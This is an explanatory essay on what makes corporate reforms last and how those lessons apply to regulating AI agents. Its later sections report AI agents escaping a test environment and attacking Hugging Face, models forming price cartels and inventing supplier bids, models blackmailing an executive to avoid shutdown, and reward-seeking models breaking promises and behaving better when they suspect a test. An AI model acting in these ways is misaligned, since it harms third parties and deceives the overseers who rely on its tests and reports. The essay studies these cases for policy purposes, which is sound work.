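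The FAA had the power to refuse Boeing a certificate, but in early December 2026 no federal agency had a general power of this kind over AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals by members of Congress, none of which was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

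- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which is closest to how the FAA treats airliners.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

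Even if AI agents needed approval before release, officials would still depend on the developer if they had to rely on its own test results, as the FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS. Evaluators inside the company could watch the tests or run their own, but they would work among its staff and might come to share the staff's outlook. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at American power plants, limits this risk by moving them to a different site after at most seven years.

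## What made reforms of corporate conduct last

Moving inspectors between power plants may keep them independent, but this matters only if inspections change how companies behave and the change lasts after the inspector leaves. Two large reviews by criminologists pool the evidence on inspections, laws and penalties. Five well-documented reforms help explain why some improvements last and others fade.

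### What the systematic reviews found

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a Campbell Collaboration review, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched 41 databases and other sources for studies of what reduces corporate crime. They found 265 eligible studies, summarised 106, and averaged the results of similar ones in a meta-analysis. Of the 25 averages, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

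The table shows their averages for studies that compared companies at one point in time and reported correlations. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Positive numbers mean less offending.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment, such as fines or prosecution | 10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections or a bigger agency budget | 18 | −0.06 | 0.31 |
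| Several kinds of measure together | 6 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Regulatory policy does not appear to reduce offending in these studies, but eight others, which compared groups of companies under different policies, found a large and significant reduction. One possible reason for the conflict is that agencies send inspectors to the companies they already suspect. A study that does not account for this will find more offending where there are more inspections, even if the inspections reduce offending.

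Simpson and colleagues found that combining measures was the only approach with a small but consistent effect on both individuals and companies. Its advantage over punishment alone is slight, and the plausible ranges overlap almost entirely (0.01 to 0.22 for combinations and −0.02 to 0.18 for punishment). A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the differences in offending between companies.

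Simpson and colleagues rated the overall quality of the evidence as low. Older studies and those with weaker designs tended to find stronger deterrence, so better research might find even smaller effects.

Most of the same team repeated the analysis with 80 results from 58 studies in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016). They found that regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant effect on companies, and that the effect didn't appear in every type of study. Combinations of measures again did better. They recommended consistent inspections with some cooperation or education for the industry, alongside other kinds of enforcement.

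The reviewers later warned against relying too heavily on such averages. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) used their own data to argue that meta-analysis assumes every study measures the same thing, while researchers have never agreed on what counts as corporate crime. Price fixing and failing to put up a safety sign in a factory can both qualify, so an average over the two may not describe either one.

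The criminologist John Braithwaite found the 2016 conclusions credible within the limits of the data but was less interested in a common definition. He argued in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) that people want workplace safety laws enforced because they want fewer deaths and injuries, so researchers should measure those directly. The best studies of inspections measure deaths and injuries this way.

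### Random workplace inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of the firms it inspected by lottery from a list of dangerous industries. No scandal prompted these inspections, and the inspected firms differed from the others on the list only by chance. The economist David Levine and his colleagues Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions.

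In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) explained to a congressional committee why ordinary comparisons mislead. Inspectors often visit after an accident, which makes inspected firms look dangerous. Injury rates also tend to fall after a sudden rise, whether or not an inspector comes, which makes inspections look effective. Inspectors also tell firms to keep fuller injury records, so recorded injuries may rise while real ones fall. The researchers avoided this last problem by counting claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees.

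Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than uninspected firms, and their injury costs were 26% lower. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, wages or sales. By 2006, 4.4% of inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others.

The study can't show why the improvement lasted. Levine mentions corrected violations, advice from the inspector and greater awareness of safety as possible reasons. Some corrections last whatever the manager thinks about safety, such as a guard bolted to a saw. The firms also knew that Cal/OSHA could return. They all had a single site and averaged about 34 employees, so the result may not apply to multinationals.

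A larger federal trial found a similar but less certain effect. It covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates, some of which the federal safety agency, OSHA, chose by lottery for inspection between 2001 and 2010. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the study, reports 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years at the chosen workplaces, with a p-value of 0.07. OSHA inspected only about 80% of them, so the effect of an inspection was nearer 4%.

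Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. The higher figure may be partly because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, so a simple comparison understates the benefit. At about $3,400 per inspection, OSHA spent roughly $1,400 of public money for each serious injury prevented. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where a visit would help most.

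### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American reactors responded within the year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to evaluate each site.

A presentation published by the think tank CSIS describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) puts pressure on its members. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premium. If managers don't respond, INPO goes to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of executives. Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, until a review by senior executives strengthened it.

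Chief executives in the nuclear industry also face pressure from their peers. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at a yearly conference where the executives see every operator ranked from best to worst. One executive told Claims Journal (2010) that when the head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) calls, "you call him back immediately."

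Nuclear operators expected another meltdown anywhere to threaten all of them, whereas competitors in most industries gain when a rival gets into trouble. That is why Rees titled his 1994 book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*. Operators also share liability under the Price-Anderson Act, which requires every reactor owner to contribute if damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

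Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one in 2000, and reactors' output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible to about 88%. INPO was only one cause of this improvement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and some badly performing plants closed. Reliable plants are also more profitable, so owners had reasons beyond safety to improve.

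In 1996, the campaign group Project On Government Oversight gave a less flattering account in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* It reported that the NRC had not yet verified 389 important safety improvements that operators said they had made, and that 76 others were still missing across at least 62 plants. These figures are consistent with the fall in shutdowns, but they show that the regulator was still relying on operators' word for many improvements.

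Nobody has tested whether nuclear operators would keep their standards if INPO stopped evaluating plants and the owners no longer shared the cost of a large accident, because both continue.

### Siemens after 2008

The German engineering company Siemens won contracts around the world by bribing officials. Munich prosecutors raided its offices in November 2006, and its supervisory board hired an American law firm to investigate. In December 2008 Siemens settled with the American and German authorities. WilmerHale's *Siemens Agrees to Record-Setting $800 Million in FCPA Penalties* puts the total at $1.6 billion. The largest previous American penalty for foreign bribery was $44 million.

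Siemens replaced most of its top management, hired hundreds of compliance staff and built software to check the outside agents and resellers through whom it had paid many of the bribes. The settlement required an independent monitor for four years, and Siemens chose Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, for the role.

Few companies have reformed under more pressure than Siemens, but the evidence about the results is mixed. *Siemens Confidential* (2015), by the news organisation 100Reporters, drew on internal documents and monitoring reports that Siemens and the Justice Department had kept from the public. It found that staff were reporting more wrongdoing while the company was imposing fewer penalties. The rise in reports might only mean that employees trusted the new hotline, but that trust would not easily explain the fall in penalties.

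Siemens's reforms were weakest in its dealings with resellers in China. According to IMPO's *Slammed for Bribery, Siemens Ignored Red Flags*, a memo that Siemens compliance officers wrote in June 2010, while the monitor was still in place, exempted three of the company's four ways of working with Chinese import firms from its extra checks. Canadian Manufacturing reports that Chinese public records suggest resellers were still selling Siemens medical equipment to state hospitals at vastly inflated prices during the pandemic.

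An inflated price can conceal a bribe but doesn't prove one. Siemens told 100Reporters (2021) that it acts against misconduct by distributors, including by ending contracts. The documents still show how a reform can weaken without anyone repealing it. Staff have to refuse to pay bribes on every contract, unlike a saw guard, which is fitted once, and the firms most likely to pay were outside the company.

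### Factory safety in Bangladesh

The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Many Western brands had relied on private audits of the factories there, and these had not prevented the disaster. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which eventually covered about 220 brands, according to Centre for Policy Dialogue's *Industrial Safety in the RMG Sector in the Post Accord Alliance Era* (2021). (RMG stands for ready-made garments.)

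The Accord was a contract that unions could enforce through arbitration. Its engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. If an owner refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from that factory, so the owner couldn't switch to a less demanding brand in the group. A brand that paid for safe factories was also less likely to lose business to one that didn't.

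By January 2020, factories in the Bangladesh Accord had completed 91% of the required safety repairs, up from 89% a year earlier, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Accord remediation progress at 2% last year*. Progress had slowed, perhaps because the most difficult repairs came last, and only 273 factories had finished their initial list. These figures cover sprinklers, fire doors and stronger columns. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell how many factories would have made the repairs anyway.

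Bangladesh's government and factory owners wanted the Accord to leave. In June 2020 the Accord handed its work to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, which gives factory owners a share in running inspections. Fair Wear's *Update on RMG Sustainability Council RSC in Bangladesh* (2020) reports that the council agreed to keep the Accord's procedures and publish all inspection results, but the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights network, warned that the council was unprepared.

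More than a year and a half later, 1,039 factories still had repairs in progress, almost as many as at the handover, according to The Daily Star's *Not much done since Accord left*. A labour activist told the newspaper that the council had inspected too few factories during the pandemic. Centre for Policy Dialogue's *Emerging Concerns of Occupational Safety and Health of the RMG Industry* (2023) noted a small increase in accidents and deaths after the handover. Covid-19 disrupted inspections, orders and building work at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the slowdown came from the change of inspector.

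The safety gains did not vanish when the inspectors changed, because fixtures such as fire doors stayed in place. Work that still needed someone to insist on it stalled. Brands kept up part of the pressure by signing a new binding agreement in 2021.

### The cap on Wells Fargo's growth

In February 2018, after Wells Fargo had paid fines over accounts its staff opened without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and risk management. Independent Banker's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) notes that the bank also had to replace three board members.

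The asset cap on Wells Fargo cost the bank more every year it delayed reform, whereas a fine costs the same however long a company takes to reform, even if it never does. If, for example, the cap kept the bank from adding $500 billion in assets that would have earned 1% a year after costs, the bank would have lost $5 billion a year. That is more than the $3 billion it paid in 2020 to settle the federal investigations into its sales practices. Managers couldn't pay to have the cap lifted, and shareholders could compare the bank every quarter with rivals that were free to grow.

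The Federal Reserve lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap in June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it, once an outside firm had reviewed the bank's changes. The regulator found "substantial progress", as quoted by Schroeder and Anand (2025) in *Fed lifts Wells Fargo's asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*. It ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after the bank had shown that the new controls worked and had completed two outside reviews, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reports that the bank had gone from more than a dozen regulatory orders to one.

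Wells Fargo took seven years to fix its controls, a long time under such a costly sanction. The cap on its growth didn't produce quick results, and in 2022 another regulator ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts. The bank eventually met the cap's conditions, but it has been free to grow for only a year and a half, so it is too early to say whether the reforms will last.

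### The pause in foreign-bribery enforcement

Events in the United States in 2025 were a rough test of what companies do when enforcement weakens. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials for business. On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening FCPA cases for 180 days while it rewrote its guidelines. Under the new guidelines of 9 June, prosecutors are to limit burdens on American companies abroad and concentrate on cases that involve cartels, national security or harm to American competitors (Segall, Drew and Sawyer, 2026, *Anti-corruption enforcement and compliance*). The department lifted the pause the next day.

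Enforcement against foreign bribery fell sharply in 2025. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) counted seven Justice Department actions that year, only two of them against companies, and none by the SEC. That was the lowest total since the law firm began counting in 2010. The department also ended some earlier settlements ahead of schedule, including the monitorship of the mining company Glencore and agreements with four other companies, among them ABB and Honeywell (Miller & Chevalier, *FCPA Winter Review 2026*, 2026). The retreat went well beyond bribery. By late October 2026, Public Citizen had counted 205 corporate enforcement cases that the administration had dropped or reversed (Jaeger, *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases*, 2026).

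Prosecutions did not stop altogether. Segall and colleagues describe a November 2025 agreement under which the telecoms company TIGO Guatemala and its parent paid more than $118 million over bribes to Guatemalan legislators. In July 2026 the American grain company Scoular agreed to pay $10 million over bribes to Mexican officials. Some of those bribes had benefited people connected to cartels.

Investors reacted to the pause at once. *Making Bribery Profitable Again?* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2025) studied 261 companies that had faced FCPA cases or investigations. It used the movements of other shares to predict each company's share price on the day of the order, then compared the prediction with the real price. Shares in these companies rose 0.69 percentage points more than expected, a gain of about $39 billion in total. A matched group of 236 multinationals with no FCPA history showed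 no unusual gain. The 12 companies under investigation at the time gained 4.2 points by the end of the week.

Lower compliance costs would have helped both groups, so the comparison with the matched group suggests that investors also expected companies with a record of bribery to do better once punishment became less likely. This fits the earlier evidence that share prices hardly react to harm done to strangers unless the law makes the company pay.

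The gain is about $150 million per company, the same as the average FCPA fine. Avoiding fines could explain the whole gain only if investors had thought a fine almost certain, so they may also have expected lower legal bills or more profit from bribes. Crippa and colleagues' longer-term estimate, a gain of $6.5 billion per company more than a month later, is too large to attribute to the order, since it would total about $1.7 trillion across all 261 companies.

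Share prices reflect investors' expectations rather than companies' conduct, and the little evidence on conduct points the other way. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate Compliance Up Amid Scaled-Back Enforcement* (2025) reports a survey in which compliance lawyers said their clients were mostly keeping or strengthening their programmes. But lawyers who sell compliance advice have a reason to say so, and companies can keep a programme on paper while cutting its staff. By March 2026 experts were advising compliance officers on how to defend their budgets and manage with fewer resources, according to Acuris' *How CCOs Can Make the Case for Compliance in Trump 2.0*.

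Even if companies have kept their programmes, the pause was a weak test of whether reforms last without enforcement, because companies still faced a threat of prosecution. Morrison Foerster's *FCPA Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration* notes that prosecutors have five years to bring charges, which could outlast the administration, and that other countries enforce similar laws. The pause did weaken the deterrent, perhaps considerably, since American authorities had brought 59% of the world's cases against companies between 2000 and 2018, according to Crippa and colleagues.

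Evidence of new bribery will also take years to appear. *Takeaways from the Pause on Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, cites one 2024 settlement over payments made 8 to 12 years earlier and another case over conduct 10 to 21 years old. If some companies have started bribing again since February 2025, the public may not learn of it until the 2030s.

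### The conditions that recur

Five conditions recur in the reforms that worked. The table separates those that researchers have tested by experiment from those supported only by case histories.

| Condition | Experiments | Case histories |
|---|---|---|
| Checks are frequent enough that misconduct is likely to come to light | The California and federal inspection trials | Nuclear plants, Bangladeshi factories |
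| Checkers get their information independently of the company | The Gujarat pollution audits | Accord engineers, Wells Fargo's outside reviews |
| The sanction limits the business itself | None | Lost orders in Bangladesh, Wells Fargo's cap, reactor shutdowns |
| Particular people answer for the result | None | Nuclear chief executives, replaced managers at Siemens, replaced directors at Wells Fargo |
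| Rivals lose when a competitor misbehaves | None | Nuclear operators and, to a lesser extent, brands in the Accord |

Experiments support the first two conditions because regulators can choose by lottery which small firms to inspect. Regulators will not freeze the growth of banks chosen at random, so the case for the other three conditions depends on reforms that people studied because they seemed to succeed. Some failed reforms may have had the same features. Siemens paid a record penalty, changed its leaders and accepted a monitor, yet problems with its resellers apparently continued.

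How long pressure has to last seems to depend on the kind of change. Firms in California kept their improvement for at least five years after one visit, and Bangladeshi factories kept the fire doors they had installed. But unfinished repairs in Bangladesh stalled after the inspectors changed, and Siemens weakened its checks on resellers even while the monitor was there. Repairs can last after the pressure ends, but companies must repeatedly choose not to bribe or cheat, so reforms of that conduct probably need continuing pressure. This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and nobody has tested it directly.

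The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is the clearest case of failure with nearly all five conditions in place. INPO visited regularly, NRC inspectors were resident at the plant, its executives faced their peers, and the owners of every other reactor had a stake in its safety. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water.

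Both the NRC and INPO had missed the damage, which had been building up for years. In late 2001 the NRC's staff had wanted to shut the plant early to look for cracks, but the operator, FirstEnergy, persuaded the agency to let it run until February. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary paid $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement and admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections of the lid. The only missing condition was independent information, because the inspectors had relied on what the company told them about the most important question.

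## Which conditions of corporate discipline hold for AI agents

After the failure at Davis-Besse, the government could fine the plant's owner and prosecute its staff, and juries convicted two of its engineers of misleading the regulator. An AI agent that misled an inspector would have no money for a fine and could not go to prison. But some other restraints on companies apply to agents, and outside checks could in principle work better on agents than they have on companies.

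The table compares large companies with AI agents in use in late 2026 and with hypothetical agents far more capable than people. The last column is speculative.

| Restraint | Large companies | AI agents in late 2026 | Far more capable agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets to lose | Yes, up to what the company owns | None of their own, but developers and deployers have some | Only if the law lets agents own property, as A-corps would |
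| Insiders who can refuse or report | Yes, though many stay silent | Partly: developers' staff, and agents that sometimes refuse | Depends on whether agents refuse reliably |
| Individuals the state can jail | Yes, though prosecutors seldom charge senior ones | Only people at the developer or deployer | The same people, with less idea of what their agents do |
| A short delay before detection | Often not | Days in one known case, unknown for quieter misconduct | Doubtful if agents can hide what they do |
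| Outsiders who can see the facts | Only if they get evidence independently | Better than for companies in principle, but developers control access | Doubtful if agents recognise every test |
| Rivals of equal strength | Usually, with governments above them | Yes | Not if one system gets far ahead |

### Whom the law reaches now

For now, the law puts pressure on the company that trained an agent's model (the developer) and the company that put the agent to work (the deployer). A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. In 2024 a federal court in California let a plaintiff pursue the claim that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as the legal agent of the employers using it.

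Blycha and colleagues argue that because agents have already taken unauthorised and irreversible actions in published incidents, harm of that kind is foreseeable even if its exact form is not. This is their answer to a deployer who claims that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. They also believe that staff in most organisations now use agents without approval. If so, a director could be responsible for agents she has never heard of.

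The European Union's AI Act scales its maximum fines to the size of the company. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses such as social scoring, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by developers of general-purpose models. These ceilings are far above the 0.55% of yearly revenue that repeat offenders paid on average in American criminal cases, though regulators may impose much smaller fines. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, also covers software. Courts deciding whether a product is defective will consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

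In the United States, most of the law specific to advanced AI comes from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Both mainly penalise developers for failing to publish safety plans or report incidents, rather than for harm their models cause. *Superintelligence and Law* notes that both laws also refer to conduct by models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. This wording avoids deciding whether a model can have criminal intent.

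Federal law has no equivalent yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that the SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

### California's case against OpenAI

State officials can also use older laws that don't mention AI. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a testing environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint puts the number of agents at about 700 and the length of the intrusion at roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and said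 the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls on their internet access, and says it has since strengthened its safeguards. California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safety practices. No court has ruled on these claims.

The state sued on 16 November under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It blames OpenAI for using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, so it did not need to argue that an agent can be a wrongdoer.

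The size of the fine would depend on how a court counted violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two would owe $400,000 in total. If it found that they had misled a million users and counted each user as a violation, they would owe $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a court order ending them. An order that restricted how OpenAI tests its models would be more like the cap on Wells Fargo's growth than like a fine.

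A court could order OpenAI to keep its test agents off the internet, and engineers know how to do that. Training a model to stay inside an environment it could leave is harder.

### How long misconduct stays hidden

The attack came to light within days, whereas DuPont kept its knowledge of PFOA from the public for decades. But agents can do a great deal in days. If all 700 agents had run throughout the attack, they would have worked about 42,000 hours, more than a full-time employee works in 20 years.

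The victim, Hugging Face, also noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The California Attorney General says OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. That is about a third, the same share of corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues think come to light. But the two figures measure different things, because OpenAI's totals leave out any incidents it never noticed.

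Hugging Face could find the intruders because they left traces in its own systems. A shopper who pays 20 cents too much because two sellers have agreed on a price has no such evidence. Experiments in which agents run businesses are useful here because researchers can read everything the agents write.

### Agents that run a simulated business

The best-known of these experiments is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the company Andon Labs. An AI model started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. It ran the business five times, for up to 2,000 messages each.

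The experiment originally tested competence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its shortest run, though, it wrongly concluded that the business had failed, announced its closure, and tried to contact the FBI because the $2 fee was still coming out of its account.

Later models could keep the business going, and the researchers became more interested in how they did it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second version that lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to exploit the agent. In a separate Arena version, agents run competing machines.

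| Model (Anthropic) | Conduct | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined some price cartels, but largely dropped its predecessors' deceptive tactics | Less than Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Proposed cartels and lied to a supplier about a rival quote | Less than Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that called for refunds | A record average of $11,182 |

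Fable 5 misbehaved and still finished behind both of its rivals in the Arena. Its result doesn't fit the pattern that Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 might suggest on their own, in which honesty costs an agent money. The details come from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

In the five Arena runs, Fable 5 proposed every price cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Two equally collusive models would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the difference is at most weak evidence that Fable 5 is more collusive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails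 concerned coordination.

Fable 5 broke a rule it could state. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that its limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm the act does. Indian pollution auditors showed a similar pattern when they reported readings just under the legal limit.

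Another explanation is that Fable 5 thought nothing in the simulation mattered. It reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. An agent that misbehaves only in simulations would be safer than these results imply, but a company that deployed it would have to trust it to always distinguish simulations from real business.

### Agents whose goals conflict with a rule

Arbel and colleagues cite a more alarming experiment, Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, as evidence that the law needs some direct control over AI agents. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of the email system at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.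 Telling a model not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to survive, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often agents behave like this at work. The models are also more than a year old. The results do show that a model can violate a written prohibition to pursue a goal, and that models from competing developers can fail in the same way.

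An AI agent supervised by another might refuse an order, as an employee can. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* describes a 2026 test in which one model manages another that declines to do a task. The researchers recorded whether the manager threatened its subordinate and whether it lied about the result. Anthropic's models did neither, and the results differed clearly by developer. A refusal therefore protects the public only if the managing agent responds properly, which may depend on which developer's model the company uses.

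AI developers still have human insiders. The California Attorney General quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI, and California's transparency act protects some employees who report serious dangers. But after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act gave corporate whistleblowers similar protection, the share of frauds that employees exposed did not rise. Staff can report only what they see, and 700 agents produce more messages in a weekend than a safety team can read.

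### What testers can do that auditors can't

Researchers can copy an AI model, give it the same choice 300 times in identical conditions, then change a single fact to see whether its conduct changes. EY, Wirecard's auditor, couldn't run such a test on the company's managers in 2015.

Developers can also monitor an AI agent's internal activity, whereas no auditor has had a comparable view of a finance director's thoughts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of the sampled episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of being graded, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

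Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, used these advantages to study reward-seeking. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work and training strengthens whatever scored well. A reward-seeking model does what it believes the grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. The two usually coincide, so ordinary tests can't separate them. The researchers pulled them apart in three steps:

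1. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training.
2. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse.
3. They had each copy promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

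| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports or face bad consequences.

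The researchers also used harmless choices, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks, and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against all three, while the balance among the other three changed little. (The researchers included the law because they expected it to carry the least weight, so the test doesn't show how a model would treat a real criminal statute.)

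### Compliance on paper

Companies with a compliance programme that exists only on paper do much the same, satisfying whoever is checking while ignoring the purpose of the check. Volkswagen's cars controlled their emissions fully only during official tests. Siemens had rules for checking its resellers but exempted most of its Chinese business from them.

The o3 results can also be read more hopefully. Deterrence assumes an offender who responds to consequences, and the late version responded strongly. When it believed that honesty would be rewarded, it kept its promise 91% of the time, more often than the early version did. A regulator who could check everything accurately might prefer such an agent to one with vague good intentions. But no one checks everything, and an agent at work may have no grader at all, in which case its behaviour depends on its guess about who is watching.

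The evidence is limited because it comes from a single training run of one family of models and mostly from short programming tasks. These versions also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gave the released o3. Safety training may not fully solve the problem, though, since Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against deception carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

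### Why tests of AI models can fail

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. Højmark and colleagues also saw models recognise their experiments as tests. GPT-5.5, for example, took a conflict between grader and user to be a test and chose the user's preference. The researchers implanted beliefs through training partly because a model might recognise an instruction in its prompt as artificial, and they aren't sure the method will keep working on more capable models.

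Companies prepare for inspections, but a factory usually can't tell whether a purchase order comes from an inspector or a customer. A model may be able to tell tests from real work, and the better it is at this, the less a clean test result proves. With far more capable agents, examining internal activity may matter more than watching behavior.

Testers also need the developer's permission. Apollo Research could study unfinished versions of o3 because OpenAI cooperated, and an OpenAI employee carried out most of the training for the experiments. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that reflect badly on its methods, but a regulator can't rely on every developer to do the same. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew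 about.

AI models are therefore easier to examine than companies, but only for someone who has the model. The kind of independent information that was missing at Davis-Besse is technically obtainable for AI models, but developers can withhold it unless the law requires them to share it.

### Rivals that keep one another in check

Today's agents have many rivals, but rivals help the public only if they compete. In the Arena, Fable 5 needed a partner to form a cartel, and because GPT-5.5 refused, it could collude only with Opus 4.8. If every shop in a town used Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 to set prices, there might be no agent that refused to collude.

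Agents from different companies can also break the law together without any human planning it. Blycha and colleagues give price-fixing and insider trading as examples.

If AI agents become far more capable, one system may surpass all the others by so much that it has no equal, even among the agents that governments use to police it.

### Building obedience to the law into the agent

If penalties can't deter AI agents, developers could try to build agents that obey the law without them. O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", agents that have legal duties but no rights and refuse illegal orders. Such agents would not need money of their own to pay fines, and a firm staffed by them would again have workers who might refuse to break the law.

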